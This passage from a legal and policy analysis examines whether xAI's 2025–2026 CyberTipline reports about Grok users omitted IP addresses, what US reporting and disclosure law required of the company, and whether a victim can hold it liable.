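An arrest count also doesn't show how much help the police got. Jane Doe 4's stepfather could be one of the 244, since xAI reported him and the police later arrested him. xAI could count his case as a success no matter how long investigators waited for the IP address.

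## Whether xAI's reports carried users' IP addresses

NCMEC receives every CyberTipline report that xAI files, so it is the best outside judge of what those reports contained. It has declined to discuss Jane Doe 4's case, but it has told the Senate about xAI's reporting in general. Its findings make the allegation about the missing IP address plausible but don't prove it, mainly because the most serious ones concern 2025 and the disputed report dates from February 2026.

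### NCMEC's findings on the 2025 reports

Grassley (2026) wrote to NCMEC on 2 March about reports that had too little information to locate an offence. NCMEC replied on 16 March, and Grassley's staff then checked details with it on five separate days before he published the findings in April. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), xAI sent over 135,000 reports in 2025, and more than 90% of them were "originally" inactionable because they contained so little about the user.

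Ninety per cent of 135,000 is 121,500, which leaves about 13,500 reports that police could have acted on when the reports first arrived. Silverman reports that Oregon's lawyers also use the 13,500 figure in their suit, but they took it from the data given to Congress, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The 90% figure does not show how many reports lacked an IP address, because "limited user information" could mean that a report lacked an IP address, a name, an email address, or all three. A closer measure is in NCMEC's annual report, which lists xAI among 12 companies whose reports lacked enough information to determine jurisdiction more than half the time. An IP address normally gives at least a country, so most of the xAI reports without that information probably had no usable IP address.

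The committee's April release has a similar list of companies that gave no location information in at least half of their reports, but xAI is not on it. The two lists also differ on several other companies, so they probably reflect different methods or data from different dates. The committee's list may be based on xAI's reports after the company had corrected them.

xAI has not disputed any of this. In a letter to Elon Musk on 8 April, Grassley (2026) passed on NCMEC's view that xAI "has improved, but there are additional improvements that can be made", and invited the company to say if it disagreed. Fernández raised no objection in his reply and conceded that the reports had lacked useful details. Meta, which received a similar inquiry, told Grassley that the facts were "more complete and nuanced" than NCMEC's letter suggested. xAI had the same opportunity to push back, so its concession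 is a fairly good reason to accept the 90% figure.

### How xAI corrected its old reports

The Senate Judiciary Committee says that NCMEC met with xAI's staff in 2025 and eventually had to take the problem to X Corp., the affiliated company that runs the social network X. After X Corp. intervened, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more information about users, including their location.

Fernández's account is more favorable to xAI. He wrote that xAI "promptly" arranged a meeting after NCMEC complained in late 2025, and did not mention X Corp. Both accounts could be accurate if xAI met with NCMEC quickly but was slow to do what it asked. The need to involve X Corp. suggests the meeting alone did not fix the problem. But xAI had finished resubmitting the reports by 10 January 2026, so the episode lasted a few months at most.

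xAI could not have added locations to old reports unless it or X Corp. still had the data, so the resubmission also rules out a lack of data as an excuse for leaving locations out of the original reports.

It is less clear how many reports xAI corrected. The committee refers to all past reports, while Fernández refers to reports on 28,255 users. One user can be the subject of many reports, so the number of users does not show what share of the 135,000 reports xAI corrected. If those users accounted for all 135,000, each was the subject of nearly five on average.

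The same distinction affects the 90% figure. Suppose xAI filed five reports on one man and included his email address in only one. Four of the five reports, or 80%, would be inactionable on their own, but police could still find him if someone connected those four to the fifth. The share of users police had no way of finding may therefore have been lower than 90%.

Counting reports per user might explain the gap between the 127,000 reports in Fernández's letter and the 73,604 in xAI's later complaint against Harwood. If the letter counts resubmitted reports and the complaint does not, and xAI filed new reports at a steady pace all year, it would have filed about 42,000 new ones by 22 April. The other 85,000 would be resubmissions, almost exactly three for each of the 28,255 users. That number is plausible, though the close fit may be a coincidence.

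If this guess is right, it also weakens one of Oregon's arguments. Silverman reports that the state cites a jump in the combined reports of xAI and X Corp., from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, as evidence of Grok's poor safeguards. Up to 85,000 of the extra 103,000 reports could be old ones that xAI sent again in early January. xAI or NCMEC could settle this by publishing how many reports xAI resubmitted and when.

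### What the plaintiffs' lawyers leave out

According to Lieff Cabraser's announcement of the amended complaint, NCMEC had found by early 2026 that police could not use 90% of xAI's reports because xAI "declined" to include user information. The percentage slightly understates NCMEC's figure of "more than 90%".

However, the lawyers leave out the word "originally", the resubmission, and NCMEC's view that xAI had improved. They also leave out the year of the reports, so a reader could easily think that the findings, which NCMEC gave Grassley in early 2026, described xAI's reports from early 2026, including the one about Jane Doe 4's stepfather. The firm encourages this reading by presenting her case as an example of the pattern.

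Nine in ten of xAI's reports were unusable in 2025, but that rate can't be used to explain why this report, from February 2026, lacked an IP address. xAI says it had rebuilt its reporting software by then, and NCMEC wrote that it saw "significant reporting improvements" from the company in the early months of 2026.

The lawyers still have a fair point about the harm done by the original reports. If xAI filed a report in March 2025 and added the user's location in January 2026, police got the location ten months late. By then many internet providers would have deleted the records that connect an IP address to a household. A corrected report may also arrive after the investigator has closed the case.

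"Declined" is a stronger claim, because it implies that xAI chose to leave the information out. The word has some support, since xAI had the data and NCMEC had to go to X Corp. But xAI may never have connected the reporting form's fields to its user records, which the Stanford researchers describe as a common failing. Or it may have done only what it thought the law required. Michigan Public cites a March report in which NCMEC wrote that many companies leave out actionable information because the law does not require it. Leaving information out for that reason would be closer to a choice, but NCMEC was describing the industry, not xAI in particular.

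The committee's summary gives no reason for xAI's omissions, though it gives one for Amazon's AI division, whose representative told NCMEC that the company had deliberately designed its systems not to keep such data. The summary also does not explain what X Corp. did to get the reports corrected. X Corp. may have supplied engineers or login records, or it may have ordered a reluctant team to do the work. Only such an order would suggest that xAI had been refusing.

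The word "withheld" is easier to defend for reports that xAI filed after the meeting with NCMEC. By February 2026 the company had heard directly that police needed more information about its users, and had gone back through its old reports to add it. If it then filed a new report without an IP address, it could not claim that it was unaware of the need, though it could still blame a software fault.

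### Reading xAI's letter sentence by sentence

xAI's best evidence against the allegation is Fernández's statement that every report in 2026 "contains the enhanced dataset". But he describes that dataset as names, email addresses and phone numbers, and mentions IP addresses only in the separate, undated sentence that follows. Read strictly, his promise about every report in 2026 does not cover IP addresses, so it is compatible with a February report that lacked one.

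A more generous reading is that the reports did include IP addresses, since a dataset that "includes" three things may contain others. Fernández also wrote that xAI rebuilt its software to supply the information NCMEC had requested, and NCMEC almost certainly asked for something that showed where users were. He may have mentioned IP addresses in a separate sentence only because Grassley had asked a separate question about location.

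The resubmission favours the generous reading. By 10 January xAI had added location information to its old reports, and it would be strange to then leave it out of new ones. xAI may still have done so, because engineers can correct old records with a one-off script, while the software that files new reports takes longer to change. xAI was probably able to include IP addresses in its reports by February, but the letter doesn't establish that it did so every time.

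The Senate Judiciary Committee published xAI's reply in June. Its *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire, Prompts Improved Reporting* lists the addition of IP addresses as an update that xAI "is making", separate from the names, email addresses and phone numbers. That wording adds almost no evidence that the work was still unfinished, because the committee used the same phrase for most of the other companies and was summarising Fernández's letter.

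### NCMEC's update in August

NCMEC wrote to Grassley again in August 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) summarises the letter and says that xAI's reports now include a "registration or login IP address", along with details such as the user's name, date of birth and email address. It adds that xAI has changed its process so that "the majority of reports" contain location information.

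A majority could be 51% or 99%, but the wording implies that some of xAI's reports still had no location information six months after the one about Jane Doe 4's stepfather. At the pace implied by xAI's two totals for 2026, it filed between 10,500 and 32,000 reports in February. If even 1% of them lacked an IP address, that would be about 100 to 300 reports that month.

The August release does not show when xAI added IP addresses to its reports, which could have been at any time between January and August. It lists the addition among the things xAI did "following Grassley's oversight", but the same list includes the resubmission of old reports. xAI says it finished that work seven weeks before Grassley wrote to NCMEC in March, and the committee had already described the resubmission in April.

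Lieff Cabraser says the missing IP address was the one used to create the images, which is not necessarily the one used to register or log in. A report in the format that NCMEC described in August could therefore lack that address but still give police a place to start, which would make the omission much less serious.

The August release also says that xAI now includes the text of image requests "when applicable". If xAI made that change after February, its report on Jane Doe 4's stepfather may have left out what he asked for. Such gaps were common in 2025, when NCMEC received over 133,000 reports that mentioned generative AI but contained too little information to show how the user had used it.

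| Account | What it says about location or IP addresses | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Judiciary Committee, April | xAI added location information to its past reports | By 10 January, according to xAI |
| Fernández, 22 April | xAI has added IP addresses and session data | Not given |
| Senate Judiciary Committee, August | Reports include a registration or login IP address, and most have location information | Not given |

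None of these accounts establishes whether any February report included an IP address. In its statement of 23 November, which Silverman quotes, the company says that it notifies law enforcement when people try to make this material, but not what information it provides.

### The records that would settle it

Anyone with access to a copy of the report could check whether it contained an IP address and which event the address came from. They would also need to check for later versions, because xAI has corrected reports before. A copy that contains an IP address today may not match what investigators first received.

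xAI's logs would show whether the company had the address to give. If its servers recorded an IP address with the stepfather's request and the report left it out, the fault lay in the reporting. The history of changes to xAI's reporting software would show when it began to include IP addresses, and so whether this report was an exception or typical of February.

The investigators' correspondence would show whether xAI ignored them, which the report and the logs can't show. Repeated requests for an IP address would also strongly suggest that the report lacked a usable one, because an investigator who had one would have little reason to keep asking. The exact wording of the requests would matter, because the investigator might have had a login address and wanted the address linked to a particular image.

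Most of these records may stay under seal, but NCMEC could publish, without identifying anyone, the share of xAI's February reports that contained an IP address. The allegation would be hard to doubt if few reports contained one, but would need strong evidence from the case itself if nearly all did.

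## What US law required xAI to report and to hand over

Federal law lets a company decide whether to include a user's IP address in a CyberTipline report, so leaving it out is lawful. If investigators later ask for the address, whether the company can lawfully ignore them depends mainly on whether they sent a subpoena or just an email.

Two federal statutes set the rules. Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code covers reports to NCMEC and what a company must keep after sending one. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers what a company may or must give to the police.

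### When a company has to report

A provider must report "as soon as reasonably possible" after it gains "actual knowledge" of facts that point to certain federal crimes involving CSAM, child trafficking or the enticement of a minor, but the statute sets no deadline in days. PolicyRisk's *Reporting Requirements of Providers* reproduces the statute as of April 2026, and the amendment history in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* shows no change between December 2025 and June 2026. So the same wording applied in February 2026, when xAI reported Jane Doe 4's stepfather.

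A company does not have actual knowledge merely because it ought to have known. The statute also does not require providers to monitor their users or search for CSAM. So when one request set off an alert, xAI had no duty under this law to search the rest of the stepfather's account, even if doing so would have turned up thousands of images. It did have to report any images it already knew about, for instance if its staff had seen them while reviewing earlier alerts. It is debatable whether a company has actual knowledge of an image that its software has flagged but no employee has looked at.

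The reporting duty is less clear when a chatbot refuses a request. A company must report an apparent crime, but it can choose whether to report facts that suggest only that someone may be planning one. Federal law also punishes attempts to make CSAM, so a user who asks for an illegal image and is refused may already have committed a crime. But if the February request was only a sign of a planned crime, the single report that xAI allegedly sent about the stepfather was voluntary.

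A provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to make a required report faces a fine, and the US Attorney General is responsible for enforcement. Congress raised the maximum fines in the REPORT Act (*Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act*), which took effect on 7 May 2024.

| Failure to report | Maximum before the REPORT Act | Maximum now, under 100 million monthly users | Maximum now, 100 million or more |
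|---|---|---|---|
| First | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Any later one | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

The column that applies to xAI could depend on whether everyone with access to Grok through X counts as an xAI user. A single fine at any of these levels would be small for a company owned by SpaceX, but fines for many separate failures could add up.

### What the report has to contain

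The statute requires a provider to give NCMEC its own postal address, phone number, fax number, email address and a contact person, and to report the "facts or circumstances" of the apparent crime. Everything else is optional, listed as items that the report "may, at the sole discretion of the provider, include".

That list includes IP addresses twice, first as information about who the user is and then as information about where the user is. It also includes the user's email address, the time and time zone of an upload, the images themselves and the complete communication that contained them. Read literally, the law requires a company to include its own fax number but not the suspect's IP address.

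NCMEC makes the same point in a passage that Grassley quoted in his letter of 2 March, writing that "there are no legal requirements" about what information a report must include. That is slightly overstated, because the law does require contact details and the basic facts, but it does not require IP addresses.

The gap seems deliberate. The list was already optional when Congress added the words "at the sole discretion of the provider" in the CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018. Six years later, the REPORT Act changed the fines, the reportable crimes and the preservation period in the same section, but not the list. It also allowed NCMEC to issue guidelines to companies, but only on recognising trafficking and enticement.

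The plaintiffs might have a better argument about the other things they say were missing. A company can leave out the images and the user's messages, but it still has to report the facts that made the matter suspicious. An ordinary family photograph does not show a crime, so if xAI sent the photograph without describing what the stepfather had asked Grok to do with it, xAI arguably did not make the report the law requires.

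However, one line explaining that the user had requested a sexual image of the child would probably satisfy that duty. A prosecutor would also have to prove that xAI knowingly and willfully failed to report, which is difficult when the company did send something. Even if this argument succeeded, xAI would not have been required to include the IP address.

### Chatbots and AI-made images

Section 2258A applies only to a "provider". According to Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, a provider is either an electronic communication service, which lets people send and receive messages, or a remote computing service. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* describes a remote computing service as the "provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over a communications network.

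Congress wrote these definitions long before chatbots, but Grok seems to fit the second one well. A user sends text and a photograph over the internet, and xAI's computers process them and send back an image. xAI has also sent NCMEC well over 100,000 reports and does not appear to have argued publicly that the duty doesn't apply to it.

The duty extends to AI-made images of real children. Federal law still calls CSAM "child pornography", and its definition includes a picture created or altered to show an identifiable minor in sexually explicit conduct. An identifiable minor can be an adult whose childhood picture was used as the source, so it makes no difference that Jane Doe 4 was an adult when her stepfather allegedly made the images.

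The law covers a computer-generated image of an invented child only if people could not tell it from a picture of a real child. It does not cover an obvious cartoon. A separate federal obscenity law may ban such a cartoon, but providers do not have to report violations of that law.

### What xAI had to keep

A provider that submits a report must preserve its contents for a year. This requirement alone would have been little help to Jane Doe 4's investigators because, according to the plaintiffs, the report contained neither the IP address nor the generated images.

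The provider must also keep any images, data or other files that are "reasonably accessible" and may give context or additional information about "the reported material or person". An IP address in xAI's login records is additional information about the person it reported, and the other images in his account give context to the one he requested. xAI therefore probably had to keep both until February 2027, provided that it still had them when it sent the report. It would struggle to argue that they were not reasonably accessible, because online companies routinely look up a single user's logins and files.

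Fernández told Grassley that xAI keeps data for 12 months, which matches the legal minimum. A company may keep the material for longer if its purpose is to reduce child exploitation. It must also store the files securely and limit which employees can open them. The fines in Section 2258A apply only to a failure to report, so a company that deletes the material early faces no fine under it. If xAI deleted anything after it had reason to expect a lawsuit, the court could penalise it for destroying evidence.

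Police can separately require a provider to preserve records under the Stored Communications Act while they seek a court order or other legal process. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if police renew the request. Police don't need a judge's approval or a subpoena to make the request. A short letter from a Wyoming detective could have legally required xAI to keep the IP address, but not to hand it over.

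### What each kind of legal process obtains

According to an archived manual from the U.S. Department of Justice, section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act sets out the procedures that police must follow to compel a company to disclose data, and section 2702 regulates what the company may disclose voluntarily. Both sections treat the contents of communications differently from records about a customer. The table follows section 2703, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, except for contents, where it gives current practice.

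| Legal process | What police need | What it obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Authority from a statute, a grand jury or a trial, usually without a judge's approval | The customer's name, address, session times, payment details and "any temporarily assigned network address" |
| Court order | "Specific and articulable facts" that persuade a judge the records are relevant and material to an investigation | Other records about the customer, such as detailed activity logs |
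| Warrant | Probable cause, which a judge must accept | Contents, including prompts and generated images, as well as all the records above |

A subpoena is enough to obtain an IP address, because it is a temporarily assigned network address. If police wanted the address used to create the images, not just a login address, a cautious company might ask for a court order first, because a log that links every image to an address starts to look like a detailed record of the suspect's activity. That would be a reason to send the login address and explain what else was needed.

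Police would probably need a warrant to obtain the generated images. The Stored Communications Act lets them obtain some stored content with a subpoena if they notify the customer, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for stored emails. Large online companies have generally insisted on a warrant for content since then.

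It is less certain whether these rules protect what people make with a chatbot. The act, passed in 1986, covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sends, which describes an AI-generated image well. But for a remote computing service, this protection applies only if the company holds the material solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to look at it for other purposes. Many chatbot companies reserve the right to train their models on users' conversations. That could count as another purpose, which would put those conversations outside this part of the act.

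The uncertainty matters more for the images than for the IP address, because the rules on customer records contain no such condition. It also gives xAI no good excuse, since if the act did not protect the images, it did not stop xAI from giving them to the police voluntarily.

### What a company may volunteer

A provider covered by the act generally cannot give a customer's records to the police just because they ask. The customer can sue a provider that knowingly does so, but not one that discloses the records in line with a valid subpoena, order or warrant.

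Two of the act's exceptions are important here. A company may give data to NCMEC in connection with a CyberTipline report, an exception that was already in the U.S. Code (2010). It may also disclose data to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires it to act without delay. This emergency exception applies to communications (FindLaw), and a parallel one covers customer records. These exceptions permit disclosure but don't require it, so a company that refuses to use them does not violate the act.

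Another exception lets a company send contents to the police if it came across them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime. xAI could have tried to use this exception for the generated images, but a company that runs a filter designed to find something probably doesn't find it "inadvertently".

### Wyoming's own subpoena power

Investigators in Wyoming had a convenient way to demand an IP address. Under a law that began as a 2005 bill, the state's attorney general or chief deputy can issue a subpoena on "reasonable cause to believe" that someone has used an internet account to exploit or try to exploit a child. Counsel Stack's *Administrative subpoena authority for investigations of child exploitation* reproduces the law, which expressly lets a subpoena demand IP addresses. The law also requires a warrant for the contents of an account, including files that the user's activity has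 stored there, which seems to cover generated images.

A detective could not have issued the subpoena alone, but could have sought the required signature within the attorney general's office. The Division of Criminal Investigation, which runs the task force, is part of that office.

The power applies to investigations under Wyoming's child exploitation law. Fuller confirmed in a 2023 memo to state legislators, *Sexual Exploitation of Children Statutes/Computer Images*, that this law expressly covers computer-generated pictures. The division's commander has since said that it will investigate AI-generated CSAM much as it does other CSAM, according to *Uinta County Man Accused Of Using AI* (2025), a Cowboy State Daily story about a different case.

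Investigators could still have had trouble showing "reasonable cause" if xAI's report contained as little as the plaintiffs allege. The text of the stepfather's request would almost certainly have justified a subpoena, but a family photograph and an email address alone might not have, because they would not show that anyone had tried to exploit a child. In that case, xAI's omissions would have made it harder for investigators to get the subpoena they needed to obtain the missing information.

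Wyoming's attorney general must tell a legislative committee by 1 February each year how many of these subpoenas the office issued and how many recipients contested. The figures for 2026 are due by 1 February 2027. They are unlikely to settle what happened in Jane Doe 4's case, because the law doesn't require the attorney general to name companies, and a company that ignores a subpoena has not formally contested it.

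### Four versions of the unanswered requests

Michigan Public, CyberScoop and Lieff Cabraser leave open what form the requests took, and the legal consequences vary a great deal.

| What investigators sent | Did xAI have to comply? | What its silence would have breached | What police could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| An informal request for the IP address | No | Nothing in the Stored Communications Act | Serve a subpoena |
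| A valid subpoena for the IP address | Yes | The subpoena and section 2703 | Ask a court to order xAI to comply |
| A valid warrant for the images | Yes | The warrant and section 2703 | Ask the court to hold xAI in contempt |
| An emergency request | No | Nothing in the Stored Communications Act | Seek an urgent warrant |

If the request was informal, the act barred xAI from sending the IP address directly to the investigator, unless there was an emergency or another exception applied. Congress also seems to have expected police to use legal process at this stage, since another provision requires investigators to keep the information in a CyberTipline report confidential and lets them share it with a provider only where necessary to help the provider respond to legal process.

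But xAI could lawfully have helped by adding the address to its original report and resubmitting it to NCMEC. The company knew how to do this, because it had already resubmitted many of its 2025 reports. NCMEC would then have passed the address to police, because section 2258A has expressly required it since December 2025 to give them "all supplemental data included in the report". Privacy law therefore doesn't explain why xAI did nothing, although the company had no legal duty to resubmit the report.

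An informal police request might have required xAI to send NCMEC a second report. CyberScoop reports that police asked for thousands of images that Grok had made from the photograph. If police told xAI in that request that this user had generated thousands of illegal images, the company arguably gained actual knowledge of further crimes and had to report them. The plaintiffs allege that xAI sent only one report. xAI could reply that its first report already covered the same user and that a second would only have told police what they already knew. xAI could also lawfully have left the IP address out of the second report too.

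Once a provider receives a subpoena, section 2703 requires it to disclose the listed information. Wyoming's law lets the recipient ask a court to narrow or cancel the subpoena before the deadline, but the recipient cannot lawfully ignore it.

But neither section 2703 nor the Wyoming law sets a fine for ignoring a subpoena. An attorney general's subpoena is not a judge's order, so the state would have to ask a court to enforce it, and xAI would risk punishment for contempt only if it then defied the court. Since xAI is based outside Wyoming, the state might also have to show that a Wyoming court has power over the company, or go to a court elsewhere. The task force could instead have asked for help from federal agents, who can issue their own subpoenas in child exploitation cases and enforce them nationwide. Any of these routes could take weeks, and an investigator with another lead might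 sensibly follow that first. The lack of any reported court action is therefore weak evidence that police never served a subpoena.

A warrant is stronger because a judge has already approved it, so a company that ignores one is defying a court from the start. Police still depend on the company to carry it out. They normally send the warrant and wait while employees find the files, and under section 2703 no officer needs to be present. In theory officers could search the company's premises themselves, but without its help they would be unlikely to find one user's images in a data centre.

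If investigators made an emergency request, xAI's conduct could be lawful and still very hard to defend. If they knew what the user had asked for, the possibility that he was living with an 11-year-old would have been a good argument that someone was in danger of serious physical injury. Jane Doe 4 was in fact an adult, but that would not have made disclosure unlawful, because the emergency exception depends on what the company believes in good faith at the time. If xAI did not reply, police with probable cause could have asked a judge to approve a warrant by phone, possibly within hours.

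### Why a company might insist on legal process

The privacy argument for requiring a subpoena or warrant has merit. Formal process requires an investigator to name the account and justify the request to someone else, and it leaves a record that a court can examine later. If companies handed over chatbot logs whenever an officer emailed, police could read a great deal about people they had little reason to suspect.

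The Fourth Amendment adds a more technical reason. It restricts searches by the government but not those that a private company carries out for its own purposes. If the company acts as the government's agent, courts treat its search as a police search, and a judge may exclude whatever it finds if the police should have had a warrant. In that case, a warrant protects the prosecution as well as the user. For example, if a detective had emailed xAI and asked its staff to collect every sexual image from the stepfather's account, the staff would have been searching on behalf of the police, and the stepfather's lawyer could have tried to keep the images out of evidence at trial.

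Courts have generally not accepted that companies become government agents merely because they must report the CSAM they find. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Miller* (2020) that Google acted privately when it used hash matching to detect such files. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about Yahoo and Facebook in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). One point in the companies' favor is that section 2258A requires them to report CSAM they know about but not to search for it. The Tenth Circuit, however, held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC is either part of the government or its agent. Requests from NCMEC for more information could therefore raise the same concern as requests from the police. This may be one reason Congress has been reluctant to dictate what a report contains.

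None of this is a strong reason to leave out an IP address. A company routinely records IP addresses when it runs its service, so it can look one up without searching anybody's files. Federal appeals courts have generally held that the Fourth Amendment does not protect an IP address a user has revealed to an online company. The Stored Communications Act also allowed xAI to give NCMEC the address without a subpoena. xAI could reasonably have insisted on a warrant before giving police the contents of the account, but it had already decided that this user was suspicious enough to report.

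## Whether a victim can hold xAI liable for the missing information

Jane Doe 4 probably cannot win damages for the missing IP address alone. The law did not require xAI to include it, and another federal statute shields companies from many lawsuits about their reports. Her claims over the images are more likely to succeed, and the missing address could support them as evidence of how xAI behaved once it knew about her stepfather.

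### The claims

The original complaint, Lieff Cabraser's *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (March 2026), contains 13 counts. According to Michigan Public, the amended complaint still accuses the companies of negligence, defective design, producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking and creating a public nuisance. The published accounts don't establish whether all 13 remain.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs have to prove, in brief |
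|---|---|
| Masha's Law (three counts) | xAI knowingly produced CSAM in order to distribute it, knowingly distributed it, or knowingly possessed it, and this injured the plaintiff |
| Trafficking Victims Protection Act | xAI benefited from taking part in a venture that it knew, or should have known, was engaged in sex trafficking |
| Right of publicity | xAI knowingly used the plaintiff's likeness to advertise or sell Grok without consent |
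| Unfair competition | An unlawful or unfair business practice cost the plaintiff money or property |
| Design defect, strict liability | Grok's design was defective and harmed the plaintiff, however careful xAI was |
| Design defect, negligence | A reasonably careful company would have designed Grok more safely |
| Negligent undertaking | xAI took on the job of preventing this harm and did it carelessly, which raised the risk or led others to rely on it |
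| Negligence per se | xAI broke a law meant to protect people like the plaintiff from this kind of harm |
| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | xAI's carelessness caused serious distress |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | xAI behaved outrageously and either meant to cause distress or recklessly ignored the risk of it |
| Public nuisance | xAI unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares |

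No count in the March complaint depends on an IP address, because Jane Doe 4 had not yet joined the case. The negligence per se count comes closest, since it is based on xAI's alleged violation of section 2258A, the law on reports to NCMEC. But the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that xAI failed to report crimes, not that its reports lacked information. They also wrote that xAI "suspected" the crimes, whereas the duty to report applies only when a company has actual knowledge of them. They may have rewritten this count in July to fit Jane Doe 4's case.

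Masha's Law offers the simplest route to damages, because a winning plaintiff can take a fixed $150,000 instead of proving her losses. The March complaint describes this sum as "per victim" in one paragraph and "per violation" in another. Jane Doe 4's stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 images and videos, so she would receive $150,000 under the first reading but more than $1 billion under the second if each one counted as a violation. The first reading is far more likely to be right, because the statute doesn't set damages per image.

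Victims have won damages under this law over edited pictures. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), the Sixth Circuit upheld awards of $150,000 each to two girls after a lawyer turned ordinary photographs of them into CSAM for use in court. The lawyer had edited the pictures himself and knew what they showed, but xAI can argue that its software responded automatically and that nobody at the company knew about these particular images.

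Jane Doe 4's age is a further problem, which the Tennessee teenagers don't share. The section that provides the $150,000 is for people who were victims "while a minor", and she was in her twenties when her stepfather allegedly used Grok. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let Spencer Elden, the baby on the cover of Nirvana's *Nevermind*, sue over copies published after he grew up, but that picture dated from his childhood. Her lawyers have a fallback in section 2252A(f), which lets anyone "aggrieved" by certain CSAM crimes sue, whatever their age. It offers no fixed sum, so she would have to prove what harm xAI caused.

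### The missing address as evidence

The February report may help Jane Doe 4 more than the information missing from it. By then xAI, or at least its software, had connected this user with suspected CSAM. If Grok kept making sexual images of her after that, xAI would find it harder to claim that it didn't know. The report is much weaker evidence of what xAI knew when the user made the earlier images.

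The unanswered requests are more relevant to punitive damages, which the plaintiffs are also seeking. For state-law claims, California requires "clear and convincing" evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a plaintiff suing a company must generally trace the misconduct to an officer, director or senior manager. An executive's decision to ignore the police would be powerful evidence, but an unchecked inbox would not be unless someone senior knew about it and did nothing.

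xAI would probably object that its treatment of investigators after the report cannot explain why Grok made images before it. The plaintiffs could reply that a company's response to discovering abuse is evidence of whether it cared about the risk in the first place. That is a fair use of the allegation, but jurors could easily slide from "xAI ignored the police" to "xAI caused all 7,000 images", so a judge might limit what they could use it for.

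### Suing over a breach of the reporting duty

Section 2258A gives victims no right to sue. However, under the doctrine of negligence per se, a plaintiff can sue for negligence under state law and use a violation of the federal statute to show that the defendant was careless.

Two boys sued Twitter, now X Corp., after a trafficker coerced them into making sexual images at about 13 and a video of them appeared on the site. One boy and his mother reported it. Twitter replied that it had reviewed the posts and found no violation, and the posts drew more than 150,000 views. Twitter removed the posts and reported them to NCMEC nine days after the first complaint, when the Department of Homeland Security intervened. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (Forrest, 2025), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled that Section 230 did not block the boys' claim over the late report. The Supreme Court later declined to hear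 the case, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Supreme Court Declines Crucial Twitter Lawsuit; Congress Must Step In*, and that claim is going ahead.

The case against Twitter is the best precedent for Jane Doe 4, but Twitter allegedly knew about a video and sent no report for days, whereas xAI did send a report. Including the IP address was optional, so leaving it out broke no law that she could rely on. She would do better to argue that xAI knew about other images and never reported them, or that it sent the photograph without explaining what made it suspicious.

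The Ninth Circuit also left the lower court to decide whether state law allows such a claim. Twitter had argued that negligence per se is not a separate claim in California, and that the state rarely holds anyone liable for merely failing to act. California generally requires people to protect others from a third person's crimes only if they have a special relationship with someone involved or helped create the danger. Wyoming law might apply to Jane Doe 4 instead, which would raise similar questions.

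Her lawyers can argue that xAI helped to create the danger because Grok made the images. They can add that anyone who learns their product has put a person at risk should take reasonable steps to limit the damage, and that looking up an IP address is an easy one. xAI would reply that even if it has a duty to make Grok safer, it has no general duty to help detectives, and that Congress has already decided what companies must tell them.

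Courts have been wary of similar claims. In *Bogard v. TikTok*, a bereaved parent and other plaintiffs sued TikTok and YouTube over how the companies handled reports of harmful videos. The judge dismissed the case twice, the second time in the *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*. Goldman's *District Court Again Rejects Plaintiffs' Attempts to Manufacture Common Law Notice-and-Takedown Duties* describes the suit as an attempt to hold services liable for not acting on some reports. Jane Doe 4's case is stronger on the facts because xAI's own product allegedly made the material, but she would still need a judge to recognise a duty that no statute imposes.

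Negligent undertaking might fit better, because xAI took on the job of reporting this user and allegedly did it badly. The victim would have to show that the poor report raised the risk to her or that someone relied on it. Increased risk would be hard to show, because the police might not have heard of him without the report. To show reliance, she would need evidence that investigators gave up another lead because they expected xAI to answer.

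### The immunity for companies that report

Section 2258B of title 18 blocks civil claims against a provider "arising from the performance of" its duties to report CSAM and preserve evidence. Congress had a good reason for this, since a company may report a user wrongly and would report less readily if every mistake could lead to a lawsuit.

The immunity has exceptions for a company that:

- engages in intentional misconduct
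- acts, or fails to act, with actual malice
- recklessly disregards a substantial risk of causing physical injury, without legal justification
- acts, or fails to act, for a purpose unrelated to its duties under the reporting and disclosure laws

xAI has the better argument about the blank field. The plaintiffs' best argument is that failing to do something is not "performance", so the law protects a company from lawsuits by the users it reports, but not when it leaves the police without the information they need. However, the exceptions to the immunity cover a company that "failed to act", and Congress would hardly have needed those words if the immunity never covered failures. xAI also did file a report, with contents that the law allowed.

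The immunity arguably does not cover a claim about xAI's failure to answer investigators' requests, because responding to a detective is not a reporting or preservation duty under section 2258A. Jane Doe 4 would still have to show that xAI had a duty to answer her investigators. A subpoena would create a duty to the state, but not obviously one to her.

If the immunity applies, the plaintiffs would probably rely on the exceptions for intentional misconduct and recklessness. Deliberately leaving an optional field blank isn't obviously misconduct. Leaving out IP addresses so that fewer Grok users would be arrested would look more like misconduct, but nobody has publicly alleged that xAI did this.

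The request that led to the report could help show recklessness, because anyone at xAI who read it should have worried that the user might hurt a real child. If software filed the report without a person seeing it, the plaintiffs would struggle to show that anyone at xAI disregarded that danger. xAI would find it harder to claim ignorance once an investigator had written to the company. Jane Doe 4 was an adult by then, so xAI would also question whether she was at risk of physical injury.

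The Ninth Circuit didn't discuss section 2258B in its opinion in the Twitter case. Even if xAI's Section 230 defense failed, it could therefore still ask the court to dismiss a claim about its report based on the immunity in section 2258B.

### Section 230 and who made the images

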